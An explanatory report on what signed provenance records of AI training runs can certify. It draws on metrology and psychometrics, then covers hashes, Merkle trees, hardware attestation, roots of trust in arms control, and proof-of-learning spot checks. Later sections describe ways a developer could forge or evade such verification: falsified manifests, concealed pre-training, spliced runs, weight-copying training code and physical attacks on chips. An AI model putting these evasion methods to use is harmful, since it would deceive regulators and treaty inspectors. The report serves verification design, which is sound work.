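# What Provenance Attestation of AI Training Runs Can and Cannot Certify

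## What do provenance, traceability and validity mean?

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A developer produces the weights through a training run, in which a program works through a body of data and adjusts the weights step by step until the model does its task well. This often takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The program saves copies of the weights during the run, called checkpoints, so that the developer does not lose the whole run to a hardware fault. The developer also tests the model during or after training and reports the results. Some of those results are safety metrics, which are numbers used as evidence of how dangerous or safe the model is, such as its score on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons or the share of harmful requests it fulfils.

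An outsider cannot read directly from a finished model file which data went into the training run, how much computing power the run took or which machines did the work. Governments have reasons to want this information. A regulator whose rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power has to find out whether a model's training exceeded it. Two rival states that agree to limit training will each want some assurance, beyond a public statement, that the other is complying. One response is attestation, a signed statement by a person, an organisation or a device that something happened or that an object has a given origin. Such attestations would document a model's provenance, meaning where it came from, how its makers produced it and who has held it since. The prover is the party whose claim is being examined, and the verifier is the party that examines it.

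Suppose a verifier receives a signed statement that a model failed a safety test in 2 per cent of trials. Even if the signature is genuine, the verifier still has to ask whether that figure can be traced, through checkable steps, to something that happened on a machine, and whether the failure rate on that test has much to do with the harm that worries the regulator. People easily confuse these two questions, because a good answer to one makes the figure seem trustworthy in both respects. Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate words for them.

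### Traceability in metrology

The standard definitions come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains for eight international organisations, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Entry 2.41 defines metrological traceability as a property of a measurement result that makes it possible to tie the result to a stated reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty".

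For example, an inspector checks a shopkeeper's scale with a brass weight. A regional laboratory has compared that weight with a more accurate one, which the national institute has compared with its own realisation of the kilogram. Each comparison is a calibration, which JCGM defines as having two steps. The laboratory first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to standards of known value, then uses that relation to convert later indications into results. Each comparison adds some uncertainty, and the uncertainty stated for the shopkeeper's result must include all of it.

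*Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) explains how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the definition strictly. Only results can be traceable, not instruments, laboratories or organisations, and sending a meter to NIST for calibration does not by itself make its later readings traceable. Anyone who claims traceability must define the property in question, describe the measuring system completely, state the result with its uncertainty, specify the reference as it stood at the time of the comparison, and maintain a programme of checks on both the system and the reference. This strict usage also suits AI, where at most a particular figure about a particular training run can be traceable, not the company itself.

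JCGM cautions in Note 5 to its definition that traceability "does not ensure that the measurement uncertainty is adequate for a given purpose" and does not rule out mistakes. NIST has likewise stated in its official policy since 2019 that "traceability alone does not signify or guarantee fitness for purpose". This is because, as Possolo and colleagues explain, the definition sets no limit on the size of the uncertainty. A properly documented bathroom scale that is accurate to within 3 kilograms gives traceable results, but nobody should use it to calculate a newborn's dose of medicine. The scale's documentation doesn't include the user's requirement, which JCGM calls the *target measurement uncertainty*, an upper limit that follows from the intended use. Under NIST's policy, the provider of a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must assess that claim.

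### The measurand, and how well anyone has defined it

JCGM defines a *measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition defined it as the quantity subject to measurement, and the new wording allows for a difference between what an instrument responds to and what its user wants to measure. In JCGM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the workshop is at 23 °C, where a one-metre rod is some 35 micrometres longer. Engineers can correct the figure because they know how steel expands. A voltmeter can likewise lower the voltage of the battery under test, and an electrician can correct for that from the internal resistances of the two. Both corrections rest on well-tested theory. AI testers face a similar difficulty with models that can tell when they are under test, but have no comparable theory from which to compute a correction.

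JCGM uses the term definitional uncertainty for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand" (the quantity being measured), and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. People are about a centimetre taller in the morning than in the evening, so if a question about someone's height doesn't specify the time of day, the answer can't be much more precise than a centimetre, however good the ruler. "The model's rate of harmful answers" is much less well defined. It depends on which requests the testers send, in which languages, how many attempts they allow and who judges the replies. Testers can specify all of this and get a precise figure, but it will describe the model's answers to those requests as scored by those judges, and the regulator may have wanted to know something broader.

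Many numbers in AI records are counts of arithmetic operations, items of data or failed trials. Possolo and colleagues argue that a count cannot be traceable to the International System of Units and instead needs two other reference standards, one that defines which things to count and one that assigns a value to the count. For example, before a technician can count neutrophils among 100 white blood cells, someone must have decided what a typical neutrophil looks like. A developer and a regulator could probably agree on what counts as an arithmetic operation, but they would find it much harder to agree on what counts as a harmful answer.

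Other entries in a training record, such as the name of the dataset or the version of the code, are not quantities. Metrologists call such properties nominal, and JCGM's entry for *measurement* excludes them. Possolo and colleagues take a wider view, and their examples of a measurand include the provenance of a glass fragment in a forensic investigation.

JCGM defines *verification* as the "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements", and *validation* as the special case of verification where those requirements "are adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water. Even if the procedure works flawlessly for water, a hospital that wants to use it on human serum still has to validate it for serum. Diplomats use "verification" in much the same sense for arms-control treaties. Inspectors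 gather evidence that a state fulfils the treaty's requirements, but the negotiators had to judge beforehand whether those requirements were enough to keep anyone safe.

These definitions come from the third edition, which JCGM published in 2008 and corrected in 2012. A fourth edition exists as a draft. JCGM decided in January 2026 to put the final draft to a six-month vote, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026), and the draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* gives the voting period as 21 April to 14 July 2026. Neither a result nor a published text seems to have appeared by early December. The draft renumbers traceability as entry 5.22 and adds a chapter on the examination of nominal properties. That chapter has its own form of traceability, which would suit a question like "which dataset?" better than the current edition does. JCGM's two working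 groups could not agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty, and the drafters kept the old one. One of the groups held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded, among other things, that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

### Validity comes from another tradition

Metrologists validate procedures, but the noun "validity" is used mainly in psychology and education, where researchers had to measure things they could not compare directly with a standard, such as anxiety or reading ability. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to check a test when no accepted criterion exists. They proposed stating a theory that links the supposed trait to other observable things, then seeing whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. If they do not, either the test or the theory is at fault.

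In the 1980s and 1990s, Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a test's scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. On this view, a reading test may support the statement that a child reads poorly but not a decision to hold the child back a year. Michael Kane turned the idea into a method. The tester writes out each step of the argument, from the observed performance to a score, from the score to how the person would do on similar tasks, from there to life outside the test, and finally to a decision. The tester then looks for evidence for each step, because the argument is no stronger than its weakest step.

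In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom and two colleagues objected that all this had made a simple notion complicated. They argued that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. In their view, validity doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the test or does with it.

In the sense most useful for AI agreements, validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property, for the intended use. This is close to Messick's and Kane's sense, and it suits a verifier, who has only evidence to go on and always has a particular use in mind. Borsboom's objection still applies. If "dangerousness" is a loose name for many unrelated things, then no single attribute causes the score to go up or down, and more evidence will not change that.

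Asking whether a number is traceable and whether it is valid therefore combines two traditions, metrology and psychology. Metrologists seldom need psychologists' methods for testing validity, because physicists settled long ago how the readings of most metrological instruments depend on the quantity being measured. Psychologists seldom have the calibration chains that establish traceability. Measuring training compute is somewhat like the metrologist's problem, while scoring safety seems much more like the psychologist's.

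### A worked example: alcohol in breath

The evidential breath meters that police use raise both questions. A meter sends infrared light through exhaled air and calculates the amount of ethanol from how much light the air absorbs. Operators check it with bottled gas of known ethanol content. *Comparison of Breath and Blood Alcohol Elimination Rates of Non‐Alcohol Dependent People* describes such a check on the model that the Finnish police use. The gas had a nominal concentration of 0.381 milligrams per litre, and the acceptable range was 0.362 to 0.400, about 5 per cent either way. If the gas supplier's certificate leads back through documented comparisons to a national standard, and the laboratory has worked out the uncertainty along the way, the meter's figures for breath alcohol are traceable. Forensic scientists define calibration as metrologists do, and OSAC Lexicon's *Calibration*,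 an entry in a glossary for US forensic science, copies JCGM's definition word for word.

Many drink-driving laws, however, set their limit for blood. In most US states it is 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres. To get from breath to blood one multiplies by the blood–breath ratio, and Duke University's *The breathalyzer assumes a specific blood-to-breath ratio to calculate the BAC* gives the conventional value as 2,100 to 1. A breath reading of 0.381 milligrams per litre then becomes

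0.381 mg/L × 2,100 = 800 mg/L = 0.080 g per 100 mL,

which is exactly the limit. But 2,100 is an assumption about the driver, and drivers differ. Jones and Andersson (1996), in *Variability of the Blood/Breath Alcohol Ratio in Drinking Drivers*, compared blood and breath samples from 799 people whom the Swedish police had apprehended. The mean ratio was 2,407, with 95 per cent limits of 1,981 and 2,833. The same breath reading, from the same well-calibrated meter, corresponds to quite different amounts of alcohol in the blood:

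| Blood–breath ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Blood alcohol at a breath reading of 0.381 mg/L (g per 100 mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | low end of the range, Duke University | 0.057 |
| 1,981 | lower 95 per cent limit, Jones and Andersson | 0.075 |
| 2,100 | conventional value | 0.080 |
| 2,407 | mean, Jones and Andersson | 0.092 |
| 2,833 | upper 95 per cent limit, Jones and Andersson | 0.108 |
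| 3,000 | high end of the range, Duke University | 0.114 |

The conventional value favours most drivers because it is below the average. But if the Swedish ratios followed a bell curve, about 8 drivers in 100 would have a ratio under 2,100, and the conversion would overstate the alcohol in their blood. Better calibration would do little about this. The 5 per cent tolerance of the gas check moves the converted figure between 0.076 and 0.084, whereas the Swedish limits for the ratio move it between 0.075 and 0.108, a range that even a flawless meter would barely narrow.

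Some of the spread comes from how the measurements were made. The Swedish police took blood about half an hour after the breath test, so Jones and Andersson had to adjust for the delay, and both laboratory methods have their own errors. Jones and Cowan (2020), in *Reflections on variability in the blood–breath ratio of ethanol*, list further influences, such as whether the alcohol level is rising or falling, whether the blood comes from a vein or an artery, and how the person was breathing before the breath test. A careful protocol controls some of these influences, none of which appear on the gas bottle's certificate.

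Legislators can avoid this problem by setting a limit for breath alcohol directly. Jones and Cowan point out that countries have used the blood-to-breath ratio to derive such limits from their existing blood limits. The measurand in law is then breath alcohol, which is what the meter measures, and the statute fixes one ratio for everyone. This is sensible, but it leaves legislators to justify the link between breath alcohol and dangerous driving, which no calibration can establish. A rule that sets its threshold in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, has the same structure, with compute as a proxy for whatever harm the rule is meant to prevent.

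### Custody is not calibration

A chain of signatures on the records of an AI training run establishes custody and is not equivalent to a chain of calibrations, even though the records can look much like the paperwork of a breath test. A signature, whether made by a person or by secure hardware, shows which key holder vouched for a record and whether the record has changed since. In Note 8 to its definition of metrological traceability, JCGM says that people also use "traceability" for the history of a sample, a document or an instrument, and it recommends the full term "metrological traceability" wherever there is a risk of confusion.

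Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a standard and stating how uncertain the comparison is. A device that signs a file does neither. Suppose a faulty program counts a training run's arithmetic operations and misses a third of them. If the chip signs the total, the verifier receives an authentic, unaltered, wrong number. Having ten auditors countersign it on receipt doesn't make it more accurate. A chain of calibrations ends with an uncertainty that the user can compare with the target. A chain of signatures gives no margin of error, because each signature either verifies or fails, and the verifier must ultimately trust a key or device, called the root of trust.

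Calibration also has a limitation, because metrologists mostly assume that errors are honest. The uncertainty stated on a calibration certificate does not account for an officer who swaps the gas bottle or throws away an inconvenient printout, so a defence lawyer will also want to see custody records. Custody matters more between rival states than in most laboratories, because a prover may have strong motives to deceive.

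Parts of an AI record could be calibrated in the proper sense. For example, an engineer could run the operation counter on a job whose true count is known independently, and publish the discrepancy. Calibrating a safety test this way would require reference models of known dangerousness, and none exist.

### Five questions about a certified claim

Someone who receives a certified claim about a training run, such as a compute total or a safety score, can ask five questions about it. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

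1. Is the record authentic? It should come from the stated signer, and nobody should have altered it since. Signatures are good at this. The equivalent at the roadside is whether the printout belongs to this driver's test.

2. Did the recorded event happen? A prover can sign a description of a run that never took place, or that went differently. The verifier needs something besides the prover's word, for instance a repeat of part of the computation.

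3. Is anything missing? A truthful record of one training run is compatible with a second run in another building, just as one printout under the limit is compatible with two over it in the wastepaper basket. The question concerns everything outside the record, so the record alone cannot answer it.

4. How uncertain is the quantity? Here belong the calibration, if there was one, the definition of the measurand and the stated margin of error, which the verifier has to compare with the precision that the decision requires.

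5. Does it measure what matters? For breath alcohol this is the step from breath to blood, and from blood to bad driving. Jones and Andersson could examine the first part of it because they had breath and blood from the same 799 people. The counterpart for a safety score would be test results for many models alongside the harm that each went on to do, or not do, in use.

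## How is a record of a training run made and signed?

The easiest of the five questions for engineers to answer is whether a record is authentic. They use hashes and digital signatures, which already protect software updates and online banking.

### Hashes and Merkle roots

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 64 characters. The hash of a file containing only the letter "a" begins ca978112, and the hash of a file containing only "b" begins 3e23e816. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer who hands over a hash in January can't substitute another file in June without detection. The hash also doesn't reveal the file's contents, unless they are so predictable that an outsider can guess them and check the guess by hashing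 it.

A training dataset may consist of millions of files, and a verifier won't want to store millions of hashes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces them to one. Take a dataset of four files, and write H for the hash function and + for joining two strings end to end:

A = H(file 1), B = H(file 2), C = H(file 3), D = H(file 4)

P = H(A + B), Q = H(C + D)

R = H(P + Q)

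R is the Merkle root. Changing one comma in file 3 changes C, which changes Q, which changes R. Suppose an auditor already holds R and wants to know whether file 3, a licensed novel, belongs to the dataset. The developer sends the novel together with D and P. The auditor hashes the novel to get C, hashes C + D to get Q, hashes P + Q, and checks that the result equals R. The other three files stay private. With a million files, the developer would send about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, along with the novel.

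Proving that a file is absent is harder. The developer can sort the hashes before building the tree, then show the auditor the two neighbouring entries that the file's hash would fall between. But this rules out only an exact copy, because changing one comma in a pirated novel gives it a different hash.

### From the data to the final weights

To sign a hash, the developer combines it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it.

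Before the run starts, the developer computes the Merkle root of the data and hashes the training code, the settings and the starting weights (random numbers or the weights of an earlier model). The list in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) also includes the rules for sampling the data, the versions of the software libraries, the random seeds and the type of chip. The developer puts all the hashes into one statement, signs it and registers it with an independent log that dates it. *SCITT Architecture* (2026), from the internet standards body IETF, describes such logs and compares registration with notarisation. The date matters because a developer who could commit to the inputs after the run could pick whichever ones looked best.

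During the run, software logs how many chips are working, for how long, and perhaps how many arithmetic operations they perform. Each time the program saves a checkpoint, it also hashes the checkpoint and adds the hash to the log. If every entry includes the hash of the one before, nobody can remove or insert an entry later without changing all those that follow. When the run ends, the developer hashes the final weights and signs a closing statement that links them to the opening statement.

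The link between the data and the weights is only the developer's assertion. Their hashes have no simple mathematical relation, so a developer could put any two hashes in the same statement. The checkpoints make the assertion testable, because a verifier can later repeat the computation between two of them and compare the results.

### Who signs, and what the signature establishes

Five kinds of signed record come up in proposals for checking AI training, and they have different signers.

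| Record | Who signs | What a valid signature establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest | The data's supplier, or the developer who collected it | The signer issued this list of files and hashes | Whether anyone trained on the files, or only on them |
| Developer's compute log | The developer | The developer reports these figures, and nobody has altered them since | Whether the figures are true |
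| Cloud provider's compute log | The provider | The provider reports that this customer had these chips for these hours | What the customer computed |
| Model signature | The model's publisher | The holder of this key signed exactly these files | How the weights came about |
| Report from a trusted execution environment | A key inside the processor, which the manufacturer has certified | A genuine processor started with software that has these hashes | Whether the software does what its users believe |

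C2PA, a coalition better known for labelling photographs and videos, already has a standard for signed dataset manifests. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lets the signer of a dataset list the source files as ingredients. To connect a manifest with a run, *Sentry* (2025) proposes that the chips hash the data as they load it. Each supplier signs one hash for its whole dataset, and after the last batch the software compares its own accumulated hashes with the signed ones. Training programs shuffle the data and mix several suppliers' items in one batch, so the hashing method has to give the same result whatever order the items are loaded in. A verifier who trusts the software can then know that the signed data reached the chips.

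Regulators have mostly relied on developers' own logs of compute use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and the laws that might use them. He found that neither the EU's AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, came with an independent technical way to check the reported figures. A cloud provider's log is better evidence, because the provider bills from it and has no obvious reason to understate a customer's use. Providers already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw. But Ansari notes that each provider sees only its own machines, and that a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to keep a log.

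A provider's signed log also records chip-hours, whereas the EU's AI Act counts operations. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Converting chip-hours to operations requires the chips' average speed, which somebody other than the provider has to supply. For example, ten thousand chips running for 30 days give 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, but chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30 per cent of full speed the total is 7.8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, and at 50 per cent it is 1.3 × 10²⁵, above it.

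### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a device gives a distant party signed evidence about the software it has loaded. The standard terms come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. In their example a computer starts up in layers:

1. A small program in read-only memory, which nobody can easily change, hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) and then starts it.
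2. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system and starts that. The operating system can do the same for an application.
3. The device signs the resulting hashes with keys that its maker arranged for it to have.
4. The maker separately issues an endorsement, typically a certificate which states that the key belongs to a genuine device with certain protections.

The verifier then checks the evidence in three ways, described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, the hashes must match a list of approved software, and the report must contain a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just sent. The nonce prevents the device from passing off an old report as a new one.

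Engineers call these hashes "measurements", although a program's identity is a nominal property as JCGM defines the term. The checker usually just tests whether two strings are equal.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that supports this procedure and keeps the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, builds one into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that the factory fuses a key into each chip and that the chip runs only firmware NVIDIA has signed.

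NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result of such a check. The fields cover the chip's model and identity, the versions of its firmware and driver, the state of its certificates, the nonce, and whether secure start-up and debugging are switched on. No field records the dataset, the training program or the number of operations. According to NVIDIA, the check also typically runs only once, at start-up, whereas a training run may last months.

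To get evidence about training, developers therefore have to write a program that hashes the data it reads, trains the model, hashes the weights and includes all the hashes in a signed statement. The processor attests that this program started, but the program's code determines whether the statement about the data is correct. Someone the verifier trusts has to read that code, because the attestation identifies the program without showing that it works as intended.

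### What developers can use today

Most of the existing tools come from the software industry, where attackers have slipped malicious code into widely used products. Under in-toto, a framework for software supply chains, each step in producing a program leaves a signed record, so users can check that the expected people carried out the expected steps. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains how two other projects, SLSA and Sigstore, complement in-toto. SLSA uses in-toto's format for records of how a program was built. Sigstore replaces long-lived keys with short-lived ones tied to identities people already have, such as an email account, and enters the signatures in a public log. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record contains the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the components.

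The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a signing format for AI models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of all the model's files with their hashes, and one signature covering the whole list. Publishers may use any kind of key, even one that only they vouch for. NVIDIA signs every model in its public catalogue this way, and its *Model Signature Verification* claims only that users can confirm that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has tampered with it. When the format came out, fields for training data and hardware were planned but not yet included. Google (2025) proposes signing during training and checking at every later step, provided the training infrastructure itself is trustworthy.

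Outsiders can often check where a program came from by rebuilding it themselves, rather than trusting the publisher. For more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, they can get exactly the same files. Models mostly lack this further safeguard, because retraining a large model costs too much and repeated runs with the same code and data can give different weights.

Even much simpler steps often go undocumented. Many people run quantised models, compressed copies that third parties make from the original weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of these copies and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. After supplying two missing details for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files perfectly, so the obstacle was incomplete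 records rather than the compression method. The third party could sign its copy, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest third party's signature on a corrupted copy would be just as valid.

Two research systems record the training itself. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built at Ghent University that trains the model on the developer's behalf and signs the hashes of the data, settings and results. Developers can upload inputs but cannot run their own code, which could falsify the record. For now, this restricts them to a few approved kinds of small model.

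The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, built AICert with the company Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers, to record hashes of the system software at start-up and then bind the training procedure and data to the resulting weights (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). A verifier who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. As published, AICert covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it. It can't show that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, meaning hidden harmful behaviours, because poisoned data has a hash like any other data. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm this, but they also list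 the detection of poisoned data and models as future work. A verifier also has to trust the cloud provider because the module was virtual, although Aguirre and Millet suggest that AICert removes the need for a trusted third party.

Confidential computing, the commercial name for work inside trusted execution environments, is available for AI chips. Red Hat (2026) lists NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations as supported and Rubin as still to come, and Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the main processor and the AI chips together. Ansari writes that such protection does not yet extend to several AI chips at once, but Nertney and Mandakolathur describe modes for up to eight, still far fewer than the thousands used in a large training run. Researchers at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May meeting on verifying AI development, considered current versions generally unsuitable for training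 at that scale.

### Why rivals may reject the root of trust

Each of these systems has its own root of trust, which Birkholz and colleagues describe as a component that somebody must vouch for because it produces no evidence about itself. In Ghent's platform, the root of trust is the operator. For an NVIDIA chip, it is the key fused into the chip and NVIDIA itself. NVIDIA also writes the firmware, publishes the list of approved hashes and runs a service that checks the firmware against the list. Customers can use Intel's service instead, but the certificate that identifies a chip as genuine still comes from NVIDIA.

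A bank that rents chips can reasonably accept this because it has a contract with its supplier and could sue. A Chinese inspector who received the same report would have to believe that an American company had built the chip as described, had kept its keys safe and had not certified a false device at its government's request. An American inspector would have the same doubts about a Chinese manufacturer. NVIDIA is also only one of the firms involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names the chip manufacturer TSMC, the memory maker Micron and Intel as others that could introduce weaknesses, and estimates that building mutual confidence might take years of joint work.

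*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the parties might revoke the manufacturer's keys and give the authority to approve software to a verifier of their choice. This would change whose signature is accepted, but the same companies would still have made the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* therefore calls for several countries to audit both hardware and software for hidden access. Checking the hardware seems to me harder than changing who approves the software, since inspecting a finished chip takes longer than replacing a key.

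### Protection for cloud customers, and against states

Confidential computing protects customers who rent machines against the people who run them. The customer fears a hacker, another tenant or a dishonest technician, and the cloud company wants it to work because the company sells that protection. In arms control, by contrast, the inspected state owns the machines, may gain from a false report, and can take chips to a laboratory for as long as it likes. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a checker may trust devices on its own premises but not those that others own.

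NVIDIA designed its chips' security for cloud customers. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the chips should withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Researchers have broken commercial hardware attestation more than once. Ansari judges that the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access is substantial but narrowing. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that reports from trusted hardware are probably not enough on their own when the adversary controls the data centre, and recommends adding physical measurements from outside, such as power use.

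A treaty faces a further difficulty because inspectors might need to rely on a record long after the chips that signed it are gone. Cloud companies replace their chips every few years. Cryptographic algorithms also become less secure over time, and Ansari points out that those built into a chip's circuits can't be updated, so if one fails, the owner has to replace the hardware.

### False inputs and uncalibrated counters

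Even if the keys are safe and the hardware is sound, a developer can sign something false. A manifest may describe a folder as licensed textbooks when it contains something else, and a verifier who sees only the hash can't tell. Less obviously, a developer could train a model in secret for a month, use the result as the starting weights of the declared run and label them "random initialisation". The hash would be correct, but the record would leave out a month of computing. A verifier can guard against this by asking for the random seed and the program that generated the weights, then generating them again.

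Compute figures can also be wrong without any dishonesty. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip, has counters that track arithmetic operations, but Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode switches the counters off because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A separate developer mode leaves them on. The chip's own count is therefore unavailable under its strongest protection, and the figure in a signed log will often come from software that estimates the total from the model's size and the amount of data. The signing process does not require engineers to calibrate that estimate. If it is a fifth too low, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations appears in the log as 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold.

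## How can an outsider check that the recorded run took place?

A developer who wants to hide how it trained a model can write a false record afterward. Suppose it trained the model in a very large run on pirated books but wants a regulator to believe the run was smaller and used licensed books. The developer can hash a list of licensed books, invent a log, fabricate checkpoint files, and sign everything. An independent log that dates each entry makes the forgery more tedious, because the developer has to post entries at a believable pace, but doesn't prevent it.

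Making the checkpoints fit together is much harder. In each training step, the program takes a small batch of data, computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the model's error (the gradient), and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The old weights, the batch and the settings determine the new weights, apart from some rounding. Anyone with the checkpoint from step 500, the next hundred batches and the code can therefore compute the checkpoint for step 600 and compare it with the recorded one.

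### Repeating part of the run

Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a protocol in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. They had ownership disputes in mind. If two companies claim the same model, only the one that trained it should be able to produce its history. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes the procedure. The trainer keeps a transcript, which consists of the settings, the order of the data and a checkpoint every k steps. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats only the k steps between them. If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ the repeated one, the verifier accepts the segment when

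‖W − W′‖ < ε,

meaning that the distance between the two sets of weights is below a small tolerance ε. Researchers later showed that forgers could get false transcripts past early schemes of this kind.

A government enforcing a rule on training faces a stronger opponent than a thief. The prover did train the model, so it knows the true history and can alter parts of it. It may also be willing to pay for twice the computing to break the rule unnoticed. Shavit therefore defined a stricter standard, under which the verifier's work stays below a limit J and no forger can produce an acceptable false transcript with less than F work. Shavit left open the problem of finding a method that provably meets this standard.

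Shavit also proposed a way to tie the transcript to particular chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware would pause the computation, copy the weights in the chip's memory to storage and keep a hash of them for an inspector. The moments have to be random, or the prover could load decoy weights just before each copy. In a large run each chip holds only part of the model, but that part contains millions of numbers, and no other run is likely to produce the same ones. An inspector who finds the hash can demand a transcript that leads to exactly those weights.

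The prover would also have to commit to the data and settings before the run starts. Nobody knows then which weights the firmware will copy, so the prover can't start from the copied weights and invent a training history that leads to them. Shavit adds that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods, so that the prover has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it will face.

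Inspectors could examine a sample of chips. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 H100s and each chip's weights were copied about every ten days, inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to detect a run of about 10²⁵ operations. They would then have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip that took part within 30 days of the end of the run. Watching ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of that size would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each did a thousand. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The scheme requires chipmakers to sign only firmware that makes the copies, so rivals would have the same objections to it as to any other root of trust. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage.

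### How many steps must the verifier check?

If a fraction f of the steps on record is false, a randomly chosen step is genuine with probability 1 − f. The chance that n random checks all land on genuine steps is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of detecting the fraud is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of steps that are false | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 4,605 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.996% | practically certain |
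| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 4.5% |

The formula assumes that the verifier chooses the steps after the prover has committed to the record, and that checking a false step always exposes it. The result depends on the share of false steps and not on the length of the run, which helps the verifier when the forgery is extensive. In a run of 100,000 steps, 4,605 checks repeat less than 5 per cent of the work and will very probably expose a record with 100 false steps. If only one step is false, the same number of checks will almost certainly miss it.

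A single false step can make a training record seriously misleading. A developer could join the first half of an honest run on licensed books to the second half of a different run on pirated ones, then change the labels on the data. More simply, the developer could present two genuine runs as one. In either case, only the step at the join would fail to reproduce if the verifier reran it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this a "glue-ing" attack and notes that random sampling would probably miss it, so the verifier needs a test that takes little enough computation to apply to every segment.

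### Proof-of-training-data

In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed several tests of whether a recorded run took place, under the name proof-of-training-data. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains, the verifier measures how far the weights move between neighbouring checkpoints, because splicing two runs together would usually cause a sudden jump. The verifier also tests each checkpoint on the data listed as its most recent training batch. Models fit their most recent data better than they otherwise would, so a checkpoint that doesn't show this effect probably wasn't trained on the listed batch.

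Choi and colleagues also required that the starting weights and the order of the data come from a random process the verifier can check. This rules out forgeries that depend on a carefully arranged sequence of batches. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, the model often produces the data during training, so nobody can shuffle them in advance. The experiments so far have been limited, and all the tests are rules of thumb, so someone may find a forgery that passes them.

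The training code itself can also be dishonest. A developer could hide finished weights inside the dataset and write a "training" program that simply copies them into the model. A verifier who reruns this program will get exactly the recorded result, however often the check is repeated. One answer is to insist that the program have the structure of ordinary training:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far),

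where u is a short and simple rule. The verifier calculates the gradients with separate code and runs each part of the developer's program in isolation. A forger would then have to disguise the copying as a sequence of plausible gradients, which looks considerably harder, although nobody has proved that it is impossible.

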